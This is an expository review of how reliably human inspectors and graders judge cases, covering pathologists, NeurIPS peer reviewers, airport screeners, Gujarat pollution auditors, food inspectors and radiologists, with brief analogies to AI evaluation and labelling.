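Pathologists also place cases on a scale, and their agreement depends heavily on where a case falls on it. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. They sorted the biopsies into four categories of increasing severity, including atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct). A panel of three experts had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case.

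| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The pathologists matched the reference in 75% of all readings but in fewer than half of the atypia readings, partly because atypia is a middle category, with a boundary on each side. Suppose a pathologist's impression of a slide varies from one reading to the next along a bell curve, and the case lies one standard deviation from the nearest category boundary. If the case belongs to a category at the end of the scale, which has only one boundary, the pathologist will classify it correctly 84% of the time. If it belongs to a middle category with a second boundary equally far away on the other side, this falls to 68%.

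Being a middle category can't be the whole explanation, because DCIS is also one and agreement on it was 84%. Pathologists rarely mistook DCIS for invasive cancer, so the boundary between those two is probably clearer than the boundaries on either side of atypia, which are both uncertain.

#### How good was the reference?

The experts didn't always agree with each other either. Before they discussed the cases, all three gave the same diagnosis for 75% of them. Their individual diagnoses matched the eventual consensus 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. The 90% and 80% figures make the experts look more reliable than they were, because their own opinions went into the consensus.

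There was also no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. The 75% is therefore how often the pathologists agreed with three respected colleagues, and their true accuracy could be higher or lower. To check whether the panel's diagnoses were eccentric, the researchers replaced them with the participants' most common diagnosis in 17 disputed cases, and the results hardly changed. That check could not detect a mistake shared by the panel and most participants.

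The 75% also comes from an unusually hard set of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* estimates that, with the usual mix of cases, a panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses made from a single slide. It would confirm over 97% of benign and invasive diagnoses, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses. As with the cracked welds, false alarms outnumber real cases because real ones are rare. A patient told that she has atypia therefore has good reason to seek a second opinion, even though pathologists' overall agreement is high.

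### The same pathologist, months later

Two pathologists may disagree because they differ on what counts as atypia, or because one or both are inconsistent. Asking each to rate the same case again helps to separate these explanations, because a pathologist with a settled view should give the same rating.

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured how consistently pathologists classify skin biopsies. The work began after Elmore's own biopsy received three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The 118 pathologists read the same slides twice, at least eight months apart, without being told that the cases were the same. They put a slide in the same class both times 67% of the time.

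| Class | Examples | Same class on second reading | Match with expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, melanoma in situ | 60% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 72% |

The second-reading column groups slides by the pathologist's own first diagnosis, and the last column groups them by the experts' diagnosis. Consistency was again lowest in the middle of the scale, even though treatment differs between classes. The suggested treatment is to remove a margin of less than 5 mm around the mole for class II and at least 1 cm for class IV.

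A minimum error rate can also be far below the measured one. The pathologists changed their minds on 33% of slides, so at least half that share of their verdicts, or about 17%, must have been wrong. But when the last column is weighted by the number of cases in each class, they matched the experts only about 52% of the time, which is an error rate of 48% if the experts were right. The minimum is lower because pathologists often repeated a verdict that the experts rejected.

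Forty-nine pathologists also reread breast biopsies at least nine months after their first reading. They repeated their own atypia diagnoses 53% of the time, while two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. If most disagreements came from stable differences of opinion, pathologists would have agreed with themselves much more often than with each other. The small gap suggests that much of the disagreement came from individual pathologists being inconsistent, which is harder to defend as a legitimate difference of view. Fingerprint examiners were more consistent, repeating about 90% of their identifications and exclusions.

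### Two committees for the same paper

Peer reviewers, like many AI judges, judge quality, which experts can reasonably disagree about. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees did not know that any paper had a duplicate.

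| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 committees' kappa works out to about 0.34. Even this slightly overstates their agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn by their authors after seeing the first reviews, which the calculation counts as agreements. The committees disagreed on 27% of the other 764.

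The finding that attracted the most attention in 2014 was that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if another committee had chosen them. Cortes and Lawrence say the true share could have been anywhere from just over a third to just over 60%, because the experiment included so few accepted papers. The larger 2021 sample makes the estimate of about half more reliable.

The committees agreed much more on weak papers than on strong ones. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. One committee chose 29 top papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

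#### Ethics flags

The committees could also flag papers for ethical review, which is closer to what a safety monitor does. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. These counts imply that the committees agreed on about 96% of the 882 papers, yet kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

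#### Error or legitimate difference?

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. The organisers received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right.

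Some disagreements did involve mistakes. One committee might have found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked, and the organisers rejected four papers for flaws they judged fatal, although one committee had accepted them. Missing an error in a proof is like missing a crack. But the 23% disagreement rate also includes cases where experts valued a sound paper differently and may both have been right, so it is not an error rate.

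Cortes and Lawrence tried to separate the sources of variation with a statistical model of the 2014 scores:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i*. fᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder, the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of fᵢ, bⱼ and εᵢⱼ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variation was common to the reviewers and half was individual.

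Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective" and the individual part "subjective", but the model only separates opinions that reviewers share from opinions they don't, and either kind may be correct. If most reviewers favour fashionable topics, that preference raises fᵢ for papers on those topics and looks like quality. If only one reviewer notices a fatal flaw, the low score goes into εᵢⱼ and looks like personal taste.

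Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would be consistent but not correct. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for different reviewers to make different ones, because consistent errors would exclude the same type of paper every time. Replacing many human graders with a single AI judge carries the same risk.

As an outside check, they compared the 2014 scores, which had helped decide which papers were accepted, with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. The scores barely predicted citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05, not significant) and predicted them weakly among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers had mostly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

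## Inspectors observed at work

Inspectors on the job face pressures that participants in a study usually don't. A client may want a clean report, and a long inspection may mean getting home late. Researchers have measured how such pressures change verdicts, but they seldom know the correct verdict for each item in the field, so they have had to use substitutes.

### Undercover tests at airports

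Covert tests are blind tests in which an investigator posing as a passenger tries to carry a mock bomb or banned weapon through a checkpoint.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of only 4%. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. In November 2017, ABC News reported on a later round of tests. A source familiar with the results said that screening had failed more than half the time. When asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied that this was in the ballpark.

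The department classified the detailed results, so both failure rates come from leaks, and outsiders can't check how many airports the investigators visited, what they carried or how they hid it. The difference between 96% and roughly 80% is therefore weak evidence that screening improved. The department's inspector general published a summary of the 2017 tests that mentions weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gives no failure rate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, also left failure rates out of its 2019 review of covert testing.

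The tests may exaggerate how often screeners miss things in general, because the investigators know the system's procedures and weak points. John Pistole, then head of the agency that employs the screeners, called the investigators "super terrorists" in 2013. Most passengers with a banned item have probably forgotten about it and didn't try to hide it. A test against skilled opponents is right for judging whether a checkpoint would stop a well-prepared attacker, but it doesn't measure how often screeners find ordinary items such as penknives and water bottles.

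The published figures also leave out false alarms, which matter because a checkpoint could stop nearly every investigator by searching every bag. The failure rates reflect equipment and rules as well as people, since an investigator may get through because a scanner missed the item or because the rules didn't call for a search.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Another way to check inspectors is to send someone else to examine the same item soon afterwards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes.

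Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

To find out what the readings should have been, the researchers hired independent engineering colleges to carry out back-checks. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The results for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, were very different:

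| Particle reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Ordinary measurement error would scatter the auditors' readings in both directions, not put nearly three-quarters of them just below the limit. The back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had been aiming for the limit to save money. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings that showed plants narrowly complying, which would attract less attention than very low ones. The auditors may also have overstated pollution at some of the cleanest plants, since the back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors reported.

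Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. They therefore reported at least about two-thirds of the readings that should have shown a violation as compliant. Their detection rate was about 35% at best, even though measuring these pollutants is a routine technical task.

Back-checks are an imperfect standard for judging auditors' readings. Emissions change from day to day, and plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and turn it off afterwards. An honest auditor would then report a lower reading than the back-check. The researchers' experiment deals with much of this problem, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance at all the plants it compared.

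#### Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The study covered all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system that differed from the usual one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
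- The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings, and the auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. This allowed them to compare the two systems:

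| Share of readings within the legal limits | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the gap, leaving five points. More than 5% of the auditors' verdicts may still have been wrong, because a false "compliant" and a false "non-compliant" cancel out in this comparison. Some auditors also seem to have kept inventing numbers. Under the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

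Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant in the usual one, so better auditors choosing to join the reform can't explain the difference. When back-check readings were subtracted from the auditors' pollution readings, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out zero.

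These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, but how truthfully they reported it depended on who had hired them and who might check their work. A laboratory test of their competence would not have revealed this. A company that hires an outside evaluator for its AI systems creates a similar conflict of interest if it also decides whether to rehire the evaluator.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

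The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If a central fund paid the auditors but nobody checked their work, a plant could still pay them privately for a favourable report.

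Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants, but something else could have changed at the same time. Reports were already more truthful in the first year, before auditors faced any stated penalty for inaccuracy.

The more honest audits led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest reason to cut pollution because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

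### Two food inspectors in one restaurant

Food inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, work for the county and don't depend on restaurants for their pay, but they still disagreed often. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019) describes a trial there by Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme.

In one county, a randomly chosen half of the inspectors took part in peer review, spending one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants and other food businesses with a randomly selected colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored health code violations separately and then compared their answers. They cited major items in the code differently in 60% of inspections, although both had seen the same conditions.

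The 60% is the share of inspections with at least one disagreement, not the share of individual judgments on which inspectors disagreed. If a form had 20 items and two inspectors had a 4.5% chance of disagreeing on each, independently of the other items, they would disagree at least once in 60% of inspections. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 23% of papers on which the NeurIPS committees disagreed, since each committee gave only one verdict per paper. Inspectors were more consistent about "critical" violations, those more closely linked to food poisoning.

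Many of the disagreements were about what the rules required. In a Boston Review article, Ho and Elias describe two inspectors who both saw a restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs but disagreed about whether to cite a violation. Inspectors also disagreed about how serious a risk was. The federal model food code is nearly 800 pages long, so inspectors have a lot to interpret.

Two inspectors would probably disagree more often if they visited separately. On a joint visit, both see inside any refrigerator the leader opens, but an inspector visiting alone might never open it. Each inspector in the test also knew that a friendly colleague was watching and would soon compare notes.

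#### Finding more or writing down more?

Peer review changed how inspectors did their jobs when they worked alone. Across more than 28,000 inspections, inspectors in the peer-review programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations than they would have without it. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences among inspectors shrank.

It is less clear that the verdicts became more accurate, because nobody knew the correct verdicts. Some inspectors probably learned to look in better places. Ray Solis, who had 18 years of experience, routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart, and three colleagues mentioned learning from him. The year before, a slicer that looked spotless but hadn't been cleaned inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

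Other inspectors may only have started recording violations they already saw. The owner of a fast-food chain complained that inspectors had often coached staff verbally instead of writing violations down. In signal detection theory, the slicer is an example of better detection, while recording more of what they saw reflects a lower threshold for citing a violation. Either change would raise the number of citations and could make inspectors more alike.

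#### When the verdict has consequences

King County later required restaurants to display a rating based on their inspections, and inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. Kitchens might have become cleaner, which would explain the drop, so the county also sent independent contractors to observe how restaurants handled food. The contractors gave the restaurants no report, and their observations did not affect the ratings. The contractors found no appreciable change in risky practices during the first eighteen months. Ho and Elias suggest that the ratings had made inspectors less strict.

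Unlike in Gujarat, nobody was paying these inspectors to be lenient. They may have hesitated because a citation could now embarrass a restaurant in front of its customers. If so, the same inspector could reach different verdicts on the same kitchen depending on the consequences for the restaurant.

The county's rating system partly compensates for lenient inspectors. It compares a restaurant's average number of critical violations over its last four routine inspections with the averages of other restaurants in the same ZIP code. Inspectors mostly work in particular ZIP codes, so a strict inspector's restaurants are compared mainly with one another. But if kitchens in one area really are dirtier, the ratings will understate the difference.

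### The previous restaurant and the time of day

An agency's ordinary records can show whether inspectors' verdicts depend on things unrelated to the item being inspected. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they visited had done badly or was getting worse. The effect was stronger after bad results than after good ones.

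Inspectors also cited fewer violations as the day went on and when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The first pattern is consistent with fatigue, while the second looks more like the result of inspectors wanting to leave on time.

This was not an experiment, so the restaurants that inspectors visit late in the day might differ from those they visit early. The number of inspections per day also varies. In their online supplement, Ibanez and Toffel count 5,328 inspections that were the inspector's first of the day but only 3,618 that were the second, and on 1,790 days an inspector carried out just one. A large or troublesome business may take up a whole day, so comparing all first inspections with all later ones would mix up the effects of time of day and type of business. The results depend on how well the statistical analysis separates the two.

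The records also can't show which verdict was right. Suppose an inspector cites four violations at a restaurant after visiting a clean one, but would have cited five after visiting a dirty one. The fifth could be a real problem that closer attention would have revealed, or a trivial one that a suspicious inspector would have exaggerated. The first is probably more common, because owners have a reason to dispute an unfounded citation, but nobody complains about an overlooked violation.

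Estimates of the benefits of better scheduling deserve more caution. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018), an earlier version of the research suggested that simple changes could reveal hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year, and that Americans could avoid 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospitalisations. Food poisoning causes about 128,000 hospitalisations a year in the United States, so if the 51,000 figure is also annual, better schedules would prevent about 40% of them. That is hard to believe, because many people catch food poisoning at home, and Ho and Elias describe the evidence that inspection scores correlate with outbreaks as mixed. The finding that schedules affect citations doesn't depend on this estimate.

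### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

Differences between inspectors are easier to interpret when each receives a similar mix of cases. Ho and Elias mention that immigration judges in New York grant asylum at rates from 6% to 91%, although the courts assign cases regardless of merit. Differences between applicants can't explain a range that wide, so the judges must decide differently. But the rates don't show whether some judges are stricter or whether some are worse at recognising a valid claim.

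To separate skill from strictness, researchers also need to know something about how the cases turned out. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, had this information for pneumonia. They studied chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Their main sample contains 4.7 million cases from 1999 to 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. An X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients on average.

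The researchers calculated a diagnosis rate and a miss rate for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share of patients who had pneumonia but left without a diagnosis. The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient was diagnosed at a later visit within ten days. Because the miss rate is a share of all patients, including healthy ones, it is much smaller than the share of pneumonia cases the radiologist missed.

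#### Separating skill from threshold

Suppose that four radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 similar patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Missed | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 3.0 |
| B | 120 | 3 | 47 | 73 | 3.0 |
| C | 120 | 15 | 35 | 85 | 1.9 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 1.9 |

Only the "Diagnosed" and "Missed" columns are visible in hospital records. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often can't tell whether the patient had pneumonia in the first place, so correct diagnoses and false alarms look the same. The two visible columns are still enough for some comparisons with radiologist A:

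- B diagnosed more patients and missed fewer. This is what a lower threshold produces, so A and B may be equally skilled.
- C diagnosed more patients and also missed more. A lower threshold can't do that, so C must be less skilled.
- D diagnosed 10 fewer patients but missed 15 more. Even if all 10 of those diagnoses would have been correct, they would explain only 10 of the extra misses, so D must also be less skilled.

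None of these comparisons requires knowing how many patients had pneumonia. If the number were 60 instead of 50, and the visible columns stayed the same, each radiologist would have ten more correct diagnoses and ten fewer false alarms, so the differences between them would not change.

The comparisons require similar patients. If C had worked in a hospital with more pneumonia, C could have both diagnosed and missed more cases while being as skilled as A.

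#### What the records showed

Chan and colleagues found that patients at the Veterans Health Administration were more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia if their radiologist diagnosed it more often. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would have missed less of it. Many of the radiologists with high diagnosis rates must therefore have been like C, reading X-rays less accurately than their colleagues.

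Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The same move for miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. If about 5.1% of patients had pneumonia, as the researchers estimate, the radiologists with those two miss rates would detect roughly 96% and 65% of cases. These detection rates are rough because the true share of patients with pneumonia could have been anywhere from 1.5% to 7.3%.

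Patients whose radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often received more antibiotics, but they also came back with pneumonia more often. A researcher who assumed that all the radiologists were equally skilled would reach the absurd conclusion that antibiotics caused pneumonia.

The main threat to the finding is that some radiologists might have received sicker patients. The researchers compared 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders and found small imbalances across radiologists. They then repeated the analysis in the 44 of 104 local hospital groups where radiologists' patients did not differ significantly in age. Other characteristics were also well balanced in those groups, and the pattern was even stronger. It also held under all 1,024 combinations of statistical controls.

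The miss rate leaves out patients who went to a hospital outside the system or whose second doctor also missed the pneumonia. It wrongly includes people who caught pneumonia after the first visit, although the researchers estimated how common this was and adjusted for it. These problems make the level of the miss rate uncertain, but they are less likely to explain the differences between radiologists, since patients had no reason to return to the system more often after one radiologist read their X-ray than after another.

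The rates also reflect the work of the emergency doctor who ordered the X-ray, because the doctor and the radiologist made the diagnosis together. Radiologists were assigned almost at random, so the differences in rates show the effect of changing the radiologist, but not how a radiologist would perform without the doctor.

#### Why a weaker radiologist might diagnose more

Skill and threshold are separate in theory but may be linked in practice. A missed pneumonia can be fatal, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm. A radiologist who can't tell harmless cloudiness on an X-ray from pneumonia therefore has good reason to diagnose pneumonia in both cases.

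Chan and colleagues built a statistical model of this choice and estimated that the average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages are less certain than the basic finding because they rely on assumptions such as bell-shaped distributions of evidence.

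If the model is right, a hospital could do harm by ordering every radiologist to diagnose the same share of patients. Less skilled radiologists would have to raise their thresholds and would miss more cases. Training them to read X-rays better would help more. The King County trial made food inspectors more consistent, but consistent rates are a doubtful goal when some inspectors need a different threshold to compensate for weaker skill.

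Experience seemed to matter more than it did for the bridge inspectors at Purdue, possibly because pneumonia is common in emergency departments, while most of the bridge inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks. Radiologists who were older or read more chest X-rays were more skilled. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so some of their advantage may have come from effort.

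Developers who use human labels could apply part of this method. If they assign AI outputs to labellers at random, and each labeller handles enough of them, large differences in how often labellers flag something must come from the labellers. To learn which labellers are more skilled, developers would also need to find some of the violations they missed.

### Incentives, workload and the missing answer key

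Some of the errors in these studies would probably not appear in a laboratory. The Gujarat auditors are the clearest example, since the same firms reported differently under different terms of employment. A test participant has no client to please or restaurant owner to embarrass, and usually sees items that the researchers have chosen, in an order they have fixed. Laboratory error rates are therefore best treated as estimates of how accurate people can be when they are trying.

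Inspectors' incentives can be improved, but it is easy to reward the wrong thing. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of efforts to improve decisions in public agencies, concluded that measuring and paying for performance worsens the trade-off between quantity and quality. An inspector with a daily target has a reason to hurry. The Gujarat bonus instead rewarded auditors for agreement with a second measurement, so they could not earn it by working faster. However, it required sending a second team to the plants.

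The designs also differ in what they use in place of a known right answer, which determines the errors they can reveal:

| Study | Substitute for the right answer | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Airport tests | Items hidden by investigators | False alarms, and misses of less carefully hidden items |
| Gujarat audits | A second measurement days later | Whether emissions had changed in between |
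| King County trial | A colleague's verdict | Which inspector was right |
| Scheduling records | None | Whether extra citations were correct |
| Pneumonia records | Diagnoses at later visits | False alarms, and misses in patients who didn't return |

Re-inspecting a random sample of all items, including those that passed, would fill many of these gaps, but it is expensive when defects are rare. The weld inspector from the first section passed 867 of 1,000 welds, including 12 that were cracked. If a supervisor cut open 100 of the passed welds at random, they would find between one and two cracked welds on average. Nearly a quarter of the time, they would find none and might conclude that the inspector never missed a crack.

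## Experiments that change the conditions of inspection

The Gujarat auditors reported differently depending on who paid them, but even honest, well-trained inspectors miss more defects under some conditions than others. Experimenters have measured this by changing how common defects are, or by showing inspectors a machine's verdict before they give their own.

### Searching, then deciding

Colin Drury, an engineer who studied industrial inspection for decades, divided it into two main steps. The inspector first searches the item for anything suspicious, then decides whether what they found is a defect. A miss can happen at either step, because the inspector may never look at a crack or may look at it and take it for a scratch. A false alarm happens only at the second step, when the inspector mistakes something harmless for a defect.

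The detection rate is therefore a product:

detection rate = share of defects found × share of found defects judged correctly

An inspector who finds 80% of cracks and correctly judges 90% of those has a detection rate of 72%. With more time, the same inspector might find 95% of the cracks, which would raise the detection rate to about 86% with no improvement in judgment. But they would also find more harmless scratches that they could mistake for cracks. This explains why longer inspections tend to produce fewer misses but more false alarms.

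See and colleagues report that, across 11 data sets, the model's predictions correlated above 0.8 with inspectors' actual detections and false alarms in all but one case. A high correlation shows that the model distinguishes easier conditions from harder ones, but its predicted rates could still be too high or too low.

They also describe search as the weaker step, which fits the aircraft inspectors who mostly failed to notice flaws. In radiology, misses are split more evenly between the two steps. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017), eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of missed cancers to radiologists who never looked at the area around the cancer. In the remaining cases, the radiologist looked there but still missed the cancer.

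Whether a second look would help depends on why the first one failed. In *Errors in visual search* (2024), people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so they might well have found them on another try. They tended to miss faint targets repeatedly, much as all 30 inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks. Drawing attention to the faint targets reduced these repeated misses somewhat.

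### Rare defects

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied the share of images that contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

The miss rate would have stayed at 7% if people had kept searching and deciding in the same way, whereas the share of flags that are false alarms would still have risen through simple arithmetic.

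#### Planted cancers in a working clinic

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women with cancer, to a hospital's screening workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case was planted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session.

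| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six readers in the test session found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since readers in the test session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, so motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses. The clinic figures are imprecise because only one radiologist read each planted case. The 30% miss rate is also not the clinic's normal rate, because some of the cancers came from mammograms that an earlier radiologist had passed as normal.

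Other professionals show the same effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies of airport screeners and drivers who became less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

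How common each type of defect is may matter, as well as how common defects are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about baggage screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, if 1% of an AI system's outputs break a rule, a particular kind of violation may appear in only 0.1%, and reviewers may be worst at finding it.

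#### A higher threshold or a shorter search?

Researchers disagree about which of Drury's two steps is responsible. Inspectors who seldom see a defect may raise their threshold for flagging one, or they may stop searching sooner because they so rarely find anything.

The analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports the threshold explanation. When targets were rare, observers' thresholds were higher by about 1.8 times the typical variation between people, while d′ did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

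Eye tracking supports the other explanation. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that most misses of rare targets occur because the observer never looked at the target before answering "absent".

Error rates alone can't fully separate a shorter search from a higher threshold. Like a higher threshold, a shorter search lowers false alarms, since an inspector who looks at fewer objects has fewer harmless ones to misjudge, but it should also reduce d′. In the mammogram study, d′ works out to about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session. With so few readings in the clinic, that gap could be due to chance, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

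A third possibility is haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people who have answered "absent" many times in a row start to answer too quickly. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. But such slips probably don't explain missed cancers, since the radiologists were writing ordinary reports, not pressing a key as fast as they could.

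Haste also doesn't explain the errors people make when targets are very common. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) describes a simulated baggage search in which 98% of trials contained a target. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people made more false alarms but didn't answer "present" any faster. The paper concludes that prevalence changes both the threshold for judging each object and the point at which people give up searching. This account is the most plausible because it fits both the error rates and the eye movements.

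#### Feedback

In many laboratory studies, participants learn after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, they repeatedly hear that "absent" was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift in threshold considerably larger. Such studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs in which inspectors seldom learn whether they were right. Radiologists get little immediate feedback but still missed more cancers in the clinic, perhaps because they already knew that cancer is rare.

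Without feedback, the effect can reverse when people sort things that differ by degree. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals. As clear examples became rarer, people began to count more borderline cases as examples. This matters for AI evaluation because people who label harmful content often receive no feedback, and many violations are matters of degree. When violations are rare, labellers may miss more of them, as screeners do, or start flagging content they would have passed before.

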